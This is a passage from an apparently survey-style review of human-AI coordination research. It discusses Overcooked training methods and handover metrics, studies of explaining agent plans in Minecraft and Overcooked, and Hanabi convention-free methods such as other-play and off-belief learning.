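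where r is the ordinary reward, d is the distance from the blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Some states are essential, such as picking up a dish, and blocking them would only produce useless partners. The software therefore blocks a state less often if doing so greatly reduces the partners' score. The main agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself. It receives only the ordinary reward and doesn't know which state is blocked.

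The table shows average scores in self-play and then in cross-play with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Plain self-play training | FCP | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158, 32 | 103, 107 | 246, 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287, 41 | 159, 166 | 333, 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253, 187 | 224, 227 | 257, 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200, 10 | 128, 140 | 193, 160 |

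State blocking also came first in all five kitchens when 40 people played with the agents. It had the fewest collisions per delivered soup, and people rated its coordination smoothest.

The newest of these methods varies the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a pool of partners across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained an agent with that pool. They tested the agent with 73 participants in two kitchens it had not seen in training, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agent scored higher than five others, and participants rated it the most adaptable.

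People can do better with an AI partner than with a skilled human one. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 study with 25 participants, people averaged 3.68 with the best agent, 3.25 with an expert human partner and 2.08 with a self-play agent.

### Counting when one cook uses another's work

All of these studies treat a higher score as a sign of better coordination. *Who is Helping Whom* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the cooks in high-scoring teams relied on each other.

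They described every action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a cook can take it, and its effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the effects of the earlier one satisfy a precondition of the later one:

add(earlier action) ⊆ pre(later action)

Here "add" is the set of facts that an action makes true and "pre" is the set of its preconditions. When one cook puts an onion on the counter, that action adds the fact that an onion is there. This fact is a precondition for the other cook to pick the onion up, so the two actions form an interdependent pair.

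Biswas and colleagues call such a pair constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must contribute to the goal, for example by ending up in a soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The second condition excludes cooks who pass the same onion back and forth. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, found that agents rewarded directly for handovers did sometimes repeat local exchanges without making progress.

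The researchers also counted offers, such as putting an onion on the counter where the other cook could take it, and checked how often the other cook accepted them.

They tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, all trained with pools of varied partners. They recruited 36 university students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. The students played in two kitchens: Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is necessary. In the table, "handovers" means constructive interdependencies. The last column for each kitchen gives the share of the person's offers that the agent ignored.

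| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Handovers | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, teams with COLE scored the most, at about 76 points, or nearly four soups. Four soups take 12 onions and four dishes, but these teams averaged fewer than two constructive handovers. Across all the human teams in this kitchen, score and handovers were only weakly correlated (r = 0.19).

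The agents' games with copies of themselves show even more clearly that teams with the same score can play very differently. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's teams made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP's made 1.8.

Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. HSP and FCP ignored every onion and scored nothing. COLE and MEP ignored most of them, and scored 36 and 43 respectively. The problem was visible in these scores because the scripted cook stuck to its role. A person whose onions go unused can give up and cook alone, which raises the score and hides the agent's failure.

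*PopGen* (2026) gives a similar example with partners that do only part of the job. When the partner fetched dishes and served soup but never handled onions, an agent trained by self-play put no onions in the pot in 50 games. An agent trained by the paper's own method put in about five per game.

### Why the result differs in Forced Coordination

In Forced Coordination, score and handovers were strongly correlated (r = 0.81), and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable measure of cooperation there. They are right, but mostly because of the floor plan. Every soup needs three onions and a dish, all of which must cross the counter between the cooks, so a team needs four handovers to earn 20 points, or one for every 5 points. Dividing the average scores in the table by five gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the handover counts the researchers recorded.

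A good score in this kitchen proves that the cooks used each other's work, but not that they understood each other, since a person could just keep the counter stocked with onions and dishes. The agents ignored about two in five offers, which suggests that people often supplied things the agents didn't need at that moment.

Training methods that help in other kitchens may not help in Forced Coordination. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an agent under varying rewards for filling pots, plating soup and delivering it. In tests with 59 people, it did better than a self-play agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The cook by the pots does all three jobs there, so varying the rewards didn't make the other cook's behavior more varied.

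The handover count leaves out cooperation that doesn't involve passing anything, such as stepping aside in a corridor or using the pot that the partner has left free. Such cooperation affects the score in Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, and Kang and colleagues' collision counts capture some of it. Low interdependence in Counter Circuit therefore means the cooks rarely used each other's work, but they may still have adapted to each other's movements.

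### A small kitchen

The score can depend very little on the partner, as in this invented example. A kitchen has two pots, and a cook working alone needs 80 timesteps per soup, mostly to carry onions around a long counter. If one cook passes onions over the counter, the other can stay near the pots and make a soup every 40 timesteps. A game lasts 400 timesteps, and each soup earns 20 points.

| What the cooks do | Soups | Points | Constructive handovers |
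|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooks alone | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| One passes onions and the other uses them | 10 | 200 | 30 |
| One passes onions and the other ignores them and cooks alone | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The first two teams have the same score, but only the second depends on cooperation. In the first, a stranger who cooks equally well alone could replace either cook without changing the score.

Suppose a researcher gives one cook in the first team a perfect explanation of the other, including which pot it will fill next and when it will serve. The team's average score stays at 200, because neither cook was waiting for anything the other did. A useless explanation would give the same result as the perfect one, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

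In the third team, an explanation could double the score to 200. If the first cook learns that the partner never takes onions from the counter, the cook can stop passing onions and work alone. The explanation is accurate and useful, but it helps by ending the attempt to cooperate. Its value depends on what people would have done without it. The students in Biswas and colleagues' study kept making offers that the agents ignored, so real teams in Counter Circuit may partly resemble this one.

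### What an explanation could change

In the real Counter Circuit, passing onions is faster than walking, so better cooperation can raise the score. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe cooking alone as a safe strategy that earns a moderate score with any partner but never a top one. However, an explanation changes only what the person does. If the agent hasn't learned to pick up onions from the counter, passing won't work even if the person is told everything about the agent.

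It isn't clear that mixed teams have gained much from cooperation in this kitchen so far. Two people who each earned 60 points alone would earn about 120 together if they never got in each other's way, and the agent with the manager and worker averaged 110 with people. The comparison is rough because two cooks would sometimes block each other in the narrow corridor, but a team can clearly score 110 without the cooks using each other's work.

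Cooperation can also improve without changing the score. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of their agents with an extra reward for constructive interdependencies. The agents produced more of these interdependencies as training went on, but their task scores stayed about the same. An explanation that had the same effect on a person would look like a failure if researchers reported only the score.

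A null result in a kitchen where cooks can succeed by working separately is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. It is more informative if the researchers also report handovers, ignored offers, collisions and each player's share of the work, since these may change even when the score doesn't. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, a 2026 paper on software for such experiments, human-AI pairs performed at a constant level while the number of dishes each partner delivered varied.

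People's ratings can't replace these measures. In a second experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez gave their agent settings that encouraged or discouraged particular jobs. Each of the 116 participants could see the settings, but not change them, in some rounds and couldn't see them in others. With the score held constant in the analysis, participants found the agent more predictable when its settings were visible, but not significantly more effective. The analysis didn't test whether seeing the settings improved the score.

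Forced Coordination avoids the problem of side-by-side success, but an explanation may add little there because the wall already determines each cook's job. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that all five standard kitchens also have a single fixed recipe, so the only uncertainty about a partner is where it will go. It instead uses a version of Counter Circuit with onions, tomatoes and three possible recipes. A cook has to work out which soup the partner is making from the contents of the pot and the ingredients the partner fetches. If a wall also made the cooks depend on each other, a person who misjudged the recipe would pass the wrong ingredient, and one sentence about the partner's plan could prevent the mistake.

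## Explaining a teammate's plan in Minecraft and Overcooked

A player who knows what an AI teammate will do next can hand it the right ingredient, keep out of its way, or let it finish a job it has started. But while reading about the teammate's plans, the player isn't watching the game. If an explanation doesn't raise the score, the player may have learned nothing useful from it, or reading it may have taken as much time as it saved.

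Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) measured understanding and team performance separately in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. They ran two experiments with the same game, agent and explanations.

### Building a house together

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and build things with them. The task was to build a four-level house as quickly as possible from nearly 90 objects, mostly wooden planks and stone blocks. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and make tools, but only the person could build. They shared materials through a chest, where the agent left whatever it didn't need. The person couldn't send the agent messages but could see the game from the agent's viewpoint in a window on the screen.

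The agent made its choices with decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. It used one tree to guess what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used another to choose its own next job, based on this guess and the state of the game. Each tree reached one of four answers after two questions. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, and the agent switched between five versions of the job-choosing tree as the house was built.

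There were three conditions:

- no explanation
- a status phrase that gave only the trees' current answers, such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- the full trees, with the current path highlighted

The trees were the agent's whole decision procedure, so the explanations were faithful by construction, as in the Quizbowl study.

### Understanding the agent while watching it

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation. Every two minutes the game stopped, the display went blank, and participants answered multiple-choice questions. The questions covered three levels of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. This method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique.

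| Level | Example of a question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing now? | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Does the robot consider how much wood is in the chest? | Both explanations helped, the trees more than the phrase |
| Projection | What will the robot do next if the human repeats the current action? | Only the trees helped significantly |

The projection questions in effect test prediction, and the comprehension questions test beliefs more broadly. Explanations probably didn't improve perception because people could already see the agent's view of the game.

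Some questions were close to a memory test of the display. Someone who had seen the tree could remember whether it included the chest, while someone with no explanation had to work this out from the agent's behaviour. The results do show that people could learn a small decision tree within minutes and use it to predict the agent. But these people were only watching and had no house to build, so they could study the tree for as long as it was on the screen.

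### Building against the clock

The second study used 30 new participants, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. They each built the house once alone and then three times with the agent, once in each condition, with the conditions in random order. The researchers told them they would meet three different agents, although all three had the same programming. A written tutorial introduced each explanation, and the tutorial for the trees included questions to check that participants could read them.

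The solo building times fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 people in the faster cluster experts and the 13 in the slower cluster novices. Novices finished the house significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but not with the decision trees. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Experts also built faster when the display showed only the agent's choice of job, without its guess about what the expert was doing.

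The trees were the only explanation that improved prediction, but the phrase was the only one that made anyone faster. Consistent with the prediction results, participants rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without an explanation. Experts and novices gave similar ratings.

The researchers split the participants into experts and novices after looking at the data, which weakens the evidence. They based the split on solo times from before anyone saw an explanation, so they couldn't simply have drawn the line where it gave the best result. But they could have divided the participants in some other way or not at all, so the opposite effects in groups of 13 and 17 need repeating with groups chosen in advance. The "novices" also knew the game fairly well, so the study doesn't cover real beginners.

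Another problem is that the two studies used different people, so nobody knows whether the builders understood the trees as well as the watchers did, or whether the builders who understood the agent best finished soonest. The researchers had a good reason for using different people, since stopping a timed build to ask questions would have disturbed it. They could have avoided the interruption by asking the questions just after each build, although people might have forgotten some details by then.

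### Two readings of a slower build

Paleja and colleagues favour the interpretation that the explanations informed experts but lowered their scores, because reading them took attention away from a timed task. They suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative agent would do, so they lost more by reading about it than they gained. The results could also mean that the explanations gave experts nothing they could use.

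The second reading comes down to simple arithmetic:

change in building time = n × (a − s)

Here n is the number of times the player looks at the explanation, a is the number of seconds each look takes, and s is the average number of seconds each look saves. A look might save time by stopping the player from chopping wood that the agent is about to deliver. The numbers below are invented and assume 60 looks per build.

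| Player and explanation | Seconds per look (a) | Seconds saved per look (s) | Change in building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, phrase | 1 | 3 | 2 minutes faster |
| Novice, trees | 4 | 4 | None |
| Expert, phrase | 1 | 0.5 | 30 seconds slower |
| Expert, trees | 4 | 1 | 3 minutes slower |

These numbers reproduce the pattern in the second study even though the player learns something useful from every look. A look at the trees saves more time than a look at the phrase, as the better predictions in the first study would suggest, but the trees also take longer to read.

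If the explanations had failed, s would be zero. That could still explain why experts were slower, because people can waste time on a useless display, but it doesn't explain why the phrase made novices faster, unless that result was due to chance. For experts, s may also have been negative. Someone who knows the trees might try to steer the agent, for instance by chopping wood to make it mine stone, and this could take longer than doing the job alone.

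Participants' ratings of their workload didn't differ significantly between the conditions, which is mild evidence that the explanations didn't demand extra attention. But the questionnaire came after the build and asked about the task as a whole, and reading instead of laying blocks slows a person down without necessarily making them work harder.

The two readings make different predictions about other experiments.

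| Change to the experiment | If the explanation taught nothing useful | If reading it cost too much attention |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | The score still doesn't improve | The score improves, because reading is free |
| Explanation only before play | The score still doesn't improve | The score improves if people remember the explanation and it still applies |
| Longer practice | Any harm fades as people learn to ignore the display, but no benefit appears | Harm fades and may become a benefit as people read faster, until they know the agent well enough to do without help |

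### Messages during a game of Overcooked

Later experiments mostly used Overcooked, where the agent keeps moving while the person reads an explanation. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' two-part agent because the sub-tasks its manager chooses can be turned directly into sentences.

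The manager chooses again at every timestep, ten times a second. Eight students in a pilot found a constant stream of its choices overwhelming, so Fernandes and Sardinha sent messages only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent changed its sub-task, and at most once every six seconds. A typical message began "Now I'll" and named the sub-task.

Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit. Fourteen got no explanations, fourteen read explanations at the bottom of the screen, and ten heard them from a computer voice. Teams averaged 125.0 points without explanations and 114.2 with them. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.136), but the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out a moderate drop in score.

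Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment. One explained that they had been watching the middle of the screen. Messages they hadn't read couldn't have informed them or distracted them much. Everyone in the audio group noticed the messages and could listen without looking away, yet this group averaged 116.0 points, about the same as the text group's 112.9. If looking away were the main drawback, the audio group should have had a clearer advantage.

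The messages may also have been poor guides to the agent's behaviour. Each one accurately reported the manager's current choice, but that choice could change a tenth of a second later. One participant noticed that the agent kept announcing one action and then doing another. The Minecraft agent, by contrast, finished a job before choosing the next, so its status phrase stayed true long enough to be a reliable guide to what it would do.

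People who heard the messages also felt less of a bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people who read them and 4.7 for people who got no messages. Fernandes and Sardinha think a speaking agent sounds like a partner who will keep to a plan, but this agent couldn't do that. The quality of the computer voice, which varied between participants' browsers, may have contributed.

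In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 participants made burgers with an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini, which could write short messages about its intentions. The participants were in four groups, depending on who could send messages. They described both the benefit and the drawback of messages.

| Who could send messages | Average of each person's best scores |
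|---|---|
| Nobody | 179 |
| Only the person | 172 |
| Only the agent | 169 |
| Both | 164 |

Most people who received messages said they found it hard to pay attention to them and watched the agent's actions instead. Those who read the messages said they avoided jobs the agent was already doing. In the formula's terms, both a and s were above zero. The scores are harder to interpret. The group in which only the person could send messages also scored lower than the silent group, although nearly all of its members sent less than one message per game. Reading and writing messages therefore can't explain much of that gap, so some of the differences between groups of 16 to 18 people may just reflect who was in them.

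### Arrows on the kitchen floor

The clearest benefit in Overcooked came from an explanation that takes almost no time to read. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew arrows on the kitchen floor to show the agent's next three moves. The agents were neural networks with no readable plan, so the researchers trained a separate model on recorded games to predict their moves. In games with people, this model predicted 60% to 87% of the moves correctly, depending on the kitchen and the agent.

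Eighty-seven people played in five Overcooked kitchens. One group saw arrows showing the agent's predicted moves, another saw random arrows, and a third saw no arrows. The predictions significantly raised scores in four kitchens, both with a self-play agent and with an agent trained by fictitious co-play. Random arrows didn't help, so the benefit came from the information rather than from having arrows on the screen. In the fifth kitchen, most teams divided the work so that the players' paths hardly crossed, and knowing the agent's next move helped little.

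This result fits the idea that attention is the problem, since the arrows appeared where players were already looking and the game ran at five timesteps a second, half the speed of Fernandes and Sardinha's. But the arrows also gave players different information. A player can use an arrow immediately to avoid a collision, but after reading a sentence about a sub-task, the player still has to work out where the agent will walk.

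The arrows also show that a person may need to understand little about an agent to play better with it. They didn't indicate why the agent made its moves or what it would do in another situation. Participants who saw the predictions said they felt better able to anticipate the agent, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether they could.

### Reading the tree between rounds

An explanation that people read before play can't distract them during it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, came close to this by showing people an agent's decision tree between rounds of Overcooked. Unlike the trees in Minecraft, these came from reinforcement learning. After software removed redundant branches, the tree for one kitchen had two possible endings and the tree for the other had three. Each ending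 gave probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion, so even a person who knew the tree couldn't always predict the next action.

Fifty people played four rounds in each of two kitchens. The researchers divided them into five groups of ten:

| Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Fixed tree | The person saw nothing |
| Fixed tree | The person saw the tree |
| Editable tree | The person could change the tree |
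| Retrained tree | The agent learned from the last round, and the person saw the new tree |
| Neural network trained by fictitious co-play | The person saw nothing |

The first two rows compare the same agent with and without an explanation. Seeing the tree didn't improve the score. This counts against the attention interpretation, since people read the tree while the game was stopped. The result isn't decisive, because each group had only ten people, and a tree with two or three endings may be so simple that people could work it out by playing.

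In a kitchen where cooperation was optional but mixed soups earned more, two scripted agents scored 408 points when they shared ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. None of the groups came near 408, so they all had room to improve.

People who could edit the tree improved over the four rounds in that kitchen, and their best scores were significantly higher than those of people who could only look at it. Editing changes the agent as well as the person's knowledge, so these results don't measure the value of the explanation alone. They do suggest that some people understood the tree well enough to improve it. Their knowledge was more useful when they could change the agent's behaviour as well as their own.

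The benefit didn't extend to the kitchen where a wall forced the players to cooperate. There, the unreadable neural network scored significantly higher than every agent with a decision tree. In the other kitchen, it beat every group except the one that could edit its agent's tree.

### Play without a clock

The most direct way to test whether attention is the problem would be to give people the same agent and the same explanation in a timed and an untimed game. If it is, the explanation should help more in the untimed version. None of these experiments made that comparison, but the software for it exists. Sheng and Paleja used a version of Overcooked that moves forward only after every player has chosen an action, so a person could stop to read without losing a turn. They didn't test explanations with it, and they banned talking during play.

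A game that counts steps instead of seconds has a similar advantage. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) had people walk to one of several numbered work stations while an agent tried to guess which one and bring the right tool. The score was the number of steps until the agent arrived. Some people could always see which stations the agent had not ruled out, some could see them by pressing a button, and others never saw them.

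The agent started with equal probabilities for all the stations. Whenever the person moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. If two stations remain, each with a probability of 0.5, one step away from the first reduces its probability to 0.025, and rescaling gives about 0.05 and 0.95. That is enough for the agent to fetch the tool for the second station.

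Among 279 people, the display made no detectable difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965). People lost no points by reading it, so under the attention interpretation it should have helped if the information was useful. But people may have had little need for it, because they already knew where they were going and could often tell what the agent believed from where it went and when it waited. People with the display also took no longer to finish, so they may not have studied it much.

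Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display improved how people saw the collaboration, even though it didn't improve performance. The evidence is fairly weak. Ratings of satisfaction and workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. The improvement appeared only in written comments, which the researchers sorted with ChatGPT and then checked. Of the people without the display, 36% found the agent confusing, while 49% of those who always saw the display described trying to influence the agent. This second group may have understood the agent better, but the study had no belief test to confirm this.

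### Longer practice

If attention is the problem, explanations should hurt most at first and less as people get used to them. Fernandes and Sardinha's results fit this pattern. Scores rose by 11.2 points per game for people who heard the messages, 8.0 for people who read them and 4.6 for people who got none. The difference between having explanations and having none was only a trend (p = 0.087), and the trend was weaker still in their earlier extended abstract (p = 0.158).

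If scores changed linearly, the reported averages and slopes would put people with explanations about 18 points behind in the first game and 4 points behind in the last. If these trends were real and continued, the groups would be level after about one more game. But people would also catch up if they learned to ignore a useless display, and people who start with low scores have more room to improve. Only a lasting lead for the people with explanations would favour the attention reading, and four games weren't enough to show one.

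A longer experiment found no such lead. In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) had 60 people play 50 short games of Overcooked with a scripted agent. For half of them, the screen also showed the agent's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movement. Both groups improved with practice, but their scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.370), and the people who saw the intentions didn't gain an advantage in the later games. But they trusted the agent more and thought it contributed more to the team.

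They also pressed fewer keys than the other group. They picked up, put down and delivered things just as often, so it is more likely that they wasted fewer moves than that reading slowed them down. If so, they used the information but scored no higher for it. People who pressed more keys generally scored higher, and Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that acting alone worked better than trying to coordinate with this agent.

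## Playing Hanabi with partners who hold other conventions

Two Overcooked cooks can often do well by working separately, which limits what either could gain from an explanation of the other. Hanabi players can't work separately, because they need their partner's hints. A few misread hints can lose the game, so an agent that plays with strangers has to cope with conventions it didn't help create.

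### Why near-perfect agents fail with strangers

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. The agents differed only in their random starting values and the design of their networks. They averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another.

The agents had learned to use hints as a code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a simple example, in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. The hint must still be true, so the partner must hold a blue card, but its purpose is to convey the instruction. Self-play rewards such codes because hint tokens are scarce and a code lets a hint carry an extra instruction. But separate training runs produce different codes, as in the game with red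 and blue squares. One of Hu's agents hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

The gap of about 21 points between the two averages suggests how much a full explanation of such a code could raise scores, at least with a partner who could apply it perfectly.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes self-play so that many of these codes stop paying. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and scores unchanged. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them. The numbers aren't interchangeable, because a 1 has to come before a 2. Training works like this:

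1. At the start of each game, the software draws a random relabelling of the colours for each player.
2. Each player sees the game and gives hints in its own labels, and the software converts between them. A hint that one player gives as "blue" may reach the other as "green".
3. The learning method adjusts the agent to raise the team's score, as in ordinary self-play.

Ordinary self-play looks for the way of playing π that maximizes J(π, π), the average score of π with a copy of itself. Other-play maximizes

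E[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling, φ(π) is the same way of playing with the colours relabelled, and E is the average over all relabellings.

Suppose two agents use the five colours to say which of five cards to play. If the colour labels are fixed, the partner always picks the right card. When the labels are randomly shuffled, each colour reaches the partner unchanged only one time in five, so the partner does no better than guessing. The hint keeps its literal meaning, because the partner's cards and the stacks on the table are relabelled in the same way.

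Codes based on numbers also still work when the colours are relabelled. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with other-play tend to hint a card's number to signal that it is playable, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. Relabelling doesn't affect codes that treat all colours alike either. For example, one of Hu's agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

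| Training | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play added | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Card-prediction task added | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both added | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the card-prediction task, the agent also learns to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. This task alone improved cross-play slightly more than other-play did, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

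Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent trained with both additions and one with a published self-play agent. Nobody told them anything about either agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but still kept their points. On the same decks, the other-play agent scored higher 15 times and lower three times.

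The self-play agent scored much worse with people than in cross-play, where it had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason, which is that agents with the same architecture and training method may share implicit knowledge about one another.

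### Off-belief learning

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries and does not remove arbitrary conventions based on anything else. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs no such list. It first trains an agent to take hints literally, then adds inferences about the partner one level at a time.

They illustrate it with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which gains half a point.

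Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code and score 10 with copies of themselves. Separately trained agents disagree about the code half the time, so they average zero together, which is less than they would have scored by ending the game at once. A first-level off-belief agent removes the barrier and scores 5 with any partner trained by the same method.

It does this by having Bob interpret Alice's earlier move as if she had chosen it at random, so he learns nothing from the light. Alice, however, assumes that Bob will act sensibly from now on, so she expects him to answer correctly once he can see the animal. If she expected his future moves to be random too, removing the barrier would waste 5 points, and her best choice would be to end the game.

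In Hanabi, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a policy π₀, meaning a rule for choosing moves, that picks moves at random.
2. Train a belief model on games played by π₀. Given everything a player has seen, it estimates what cards that player holds. Random hints have no hidden purpose, so the model learns only from their literal content.
3. Train a new policy, π₁. At each turn, the software draws a possible hand from the belief model and simulates what happens next if both players follow π₁. The results determine which moves π₁ learns to prefer.
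4. Use π₁ in place of π₀ and repeat. This gives level 2, then level 3, and so on.

The value of a position to the player whose turn it is can be written as

V(history) = E[ score from state s onwards if everyone follows π₁ ]

where the average is over states s drawn from the belief model for π₀. In theory, every training run for a turn-based game should arrive at the same π₁. The best last move depends only on the belief model, which is fixed, and this settles the best move before it, and so on back to the start. A small, fixed amount of randomness in the choice of moves handles ties in the same way each time.

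The higher levels bring back conventions that another run can reproduce. Suppose a card has a one in four chance of being playable, and the partner hints its colour. At level 1, the chance remains one in four if the colour itself doesn't change the odds. At level 2, the player assumes that the hint came from a level-1 partner, who tries to share useful facts. If such a partner would give the hint three times as often for a playable card, the chance rises to one in two, since 3 × 0.25 / (3 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5.

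The table gives average two-player scores. The fourth and fifth columns are for partners that prefer to signal with numbers or with colours. The last column is for a partner trained to imitate people's games on an online site.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs of the method | Number hints | Colour hints | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
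| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored nearly 21 points without any conventions. Both the colour and the number were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. Other-play did very well with the partner that tended to give number hints, but that partner was also trained with other-play. It scored only 4 points with the partner that tended to give colour hints.

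The clone's scores are harder to interpret because the clone was a weak player. In three-player games it averaged only 17.46 with copies of itself, so its own weak play probably caused some of the lost points.

The two kinds of agent would also need very different explanations. Most of what a partner needs to know about a level-1 agent fits in one sentence saying that it takes hints literally, while explaining a self-play agent would require a long list of its conventions and what each one means.

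### Which partners people prefer

A team's score doesn't measure whether people like playing with an agent or feel that they understand it. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules. The participants didn't know which was which. Their scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly (p = 0.709), but they preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, said they understood it better and thought it understood them better.

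The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced players were especially critical of the other-play agent, while the 10 less experienced players rated the two agents about equally. Three people scored 24 points in one or two games with the other-play agent, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained after the agent ignored several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

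These ratings show that people can feel they understand one partner much better than another even when they score similarly with both. The study had no belief test, so it doesn't show whether people actually understood SmartBot better. The similarity of the scores is also uncertain, since a study of 29 people with uncontrolled decks could easily miss a moderate difference.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents and then rated the agent on six statements about teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability. The researchers analysed the last three games with each agent and correlated the total rating with the team's score and with measures taken from games between AI agents.

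| Measure | Correlation with the teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely players' moves are linked to their partners' responses (instantaneous coordination) | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's moves | 0.30 |
| Score with other agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| Variety of moves and responses taken together | 0.23 |
| Link between particular moves and particular situations (context independence) | −0.22 |
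| The team's own score with the person | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.05 (not significant) |

These figures exclude an agent that moved at random, because nobody liked it and it would dominate the comparison. The top two measures predicted people's ratings better than the team's score did. The next three are too close to the team's score to rank with confidence, because a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.05 for roughly 400 ratings.

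There are other reasons for caution. Only seven agents remained, so a measure taken from AI games could rank them correctly by chance. Siu and colleagues fitted a curve for instantaneous coordination, not a straight line, so its 0.33 doesn't mean that more is always better. A person's score over three games also depends heavily on the cards, which weakens its correlation with anything else.

Plain mistakes seem to have mattered a great deal. Participants could press a button when they found the agent's last move questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent played a card that the available information showed to be unplayable. Participants gave off-belief agents some of the highest ratings. They rated SmartBot and the other-play agent about equally this time, perhaps because the 2021 group had included so many experienced players.

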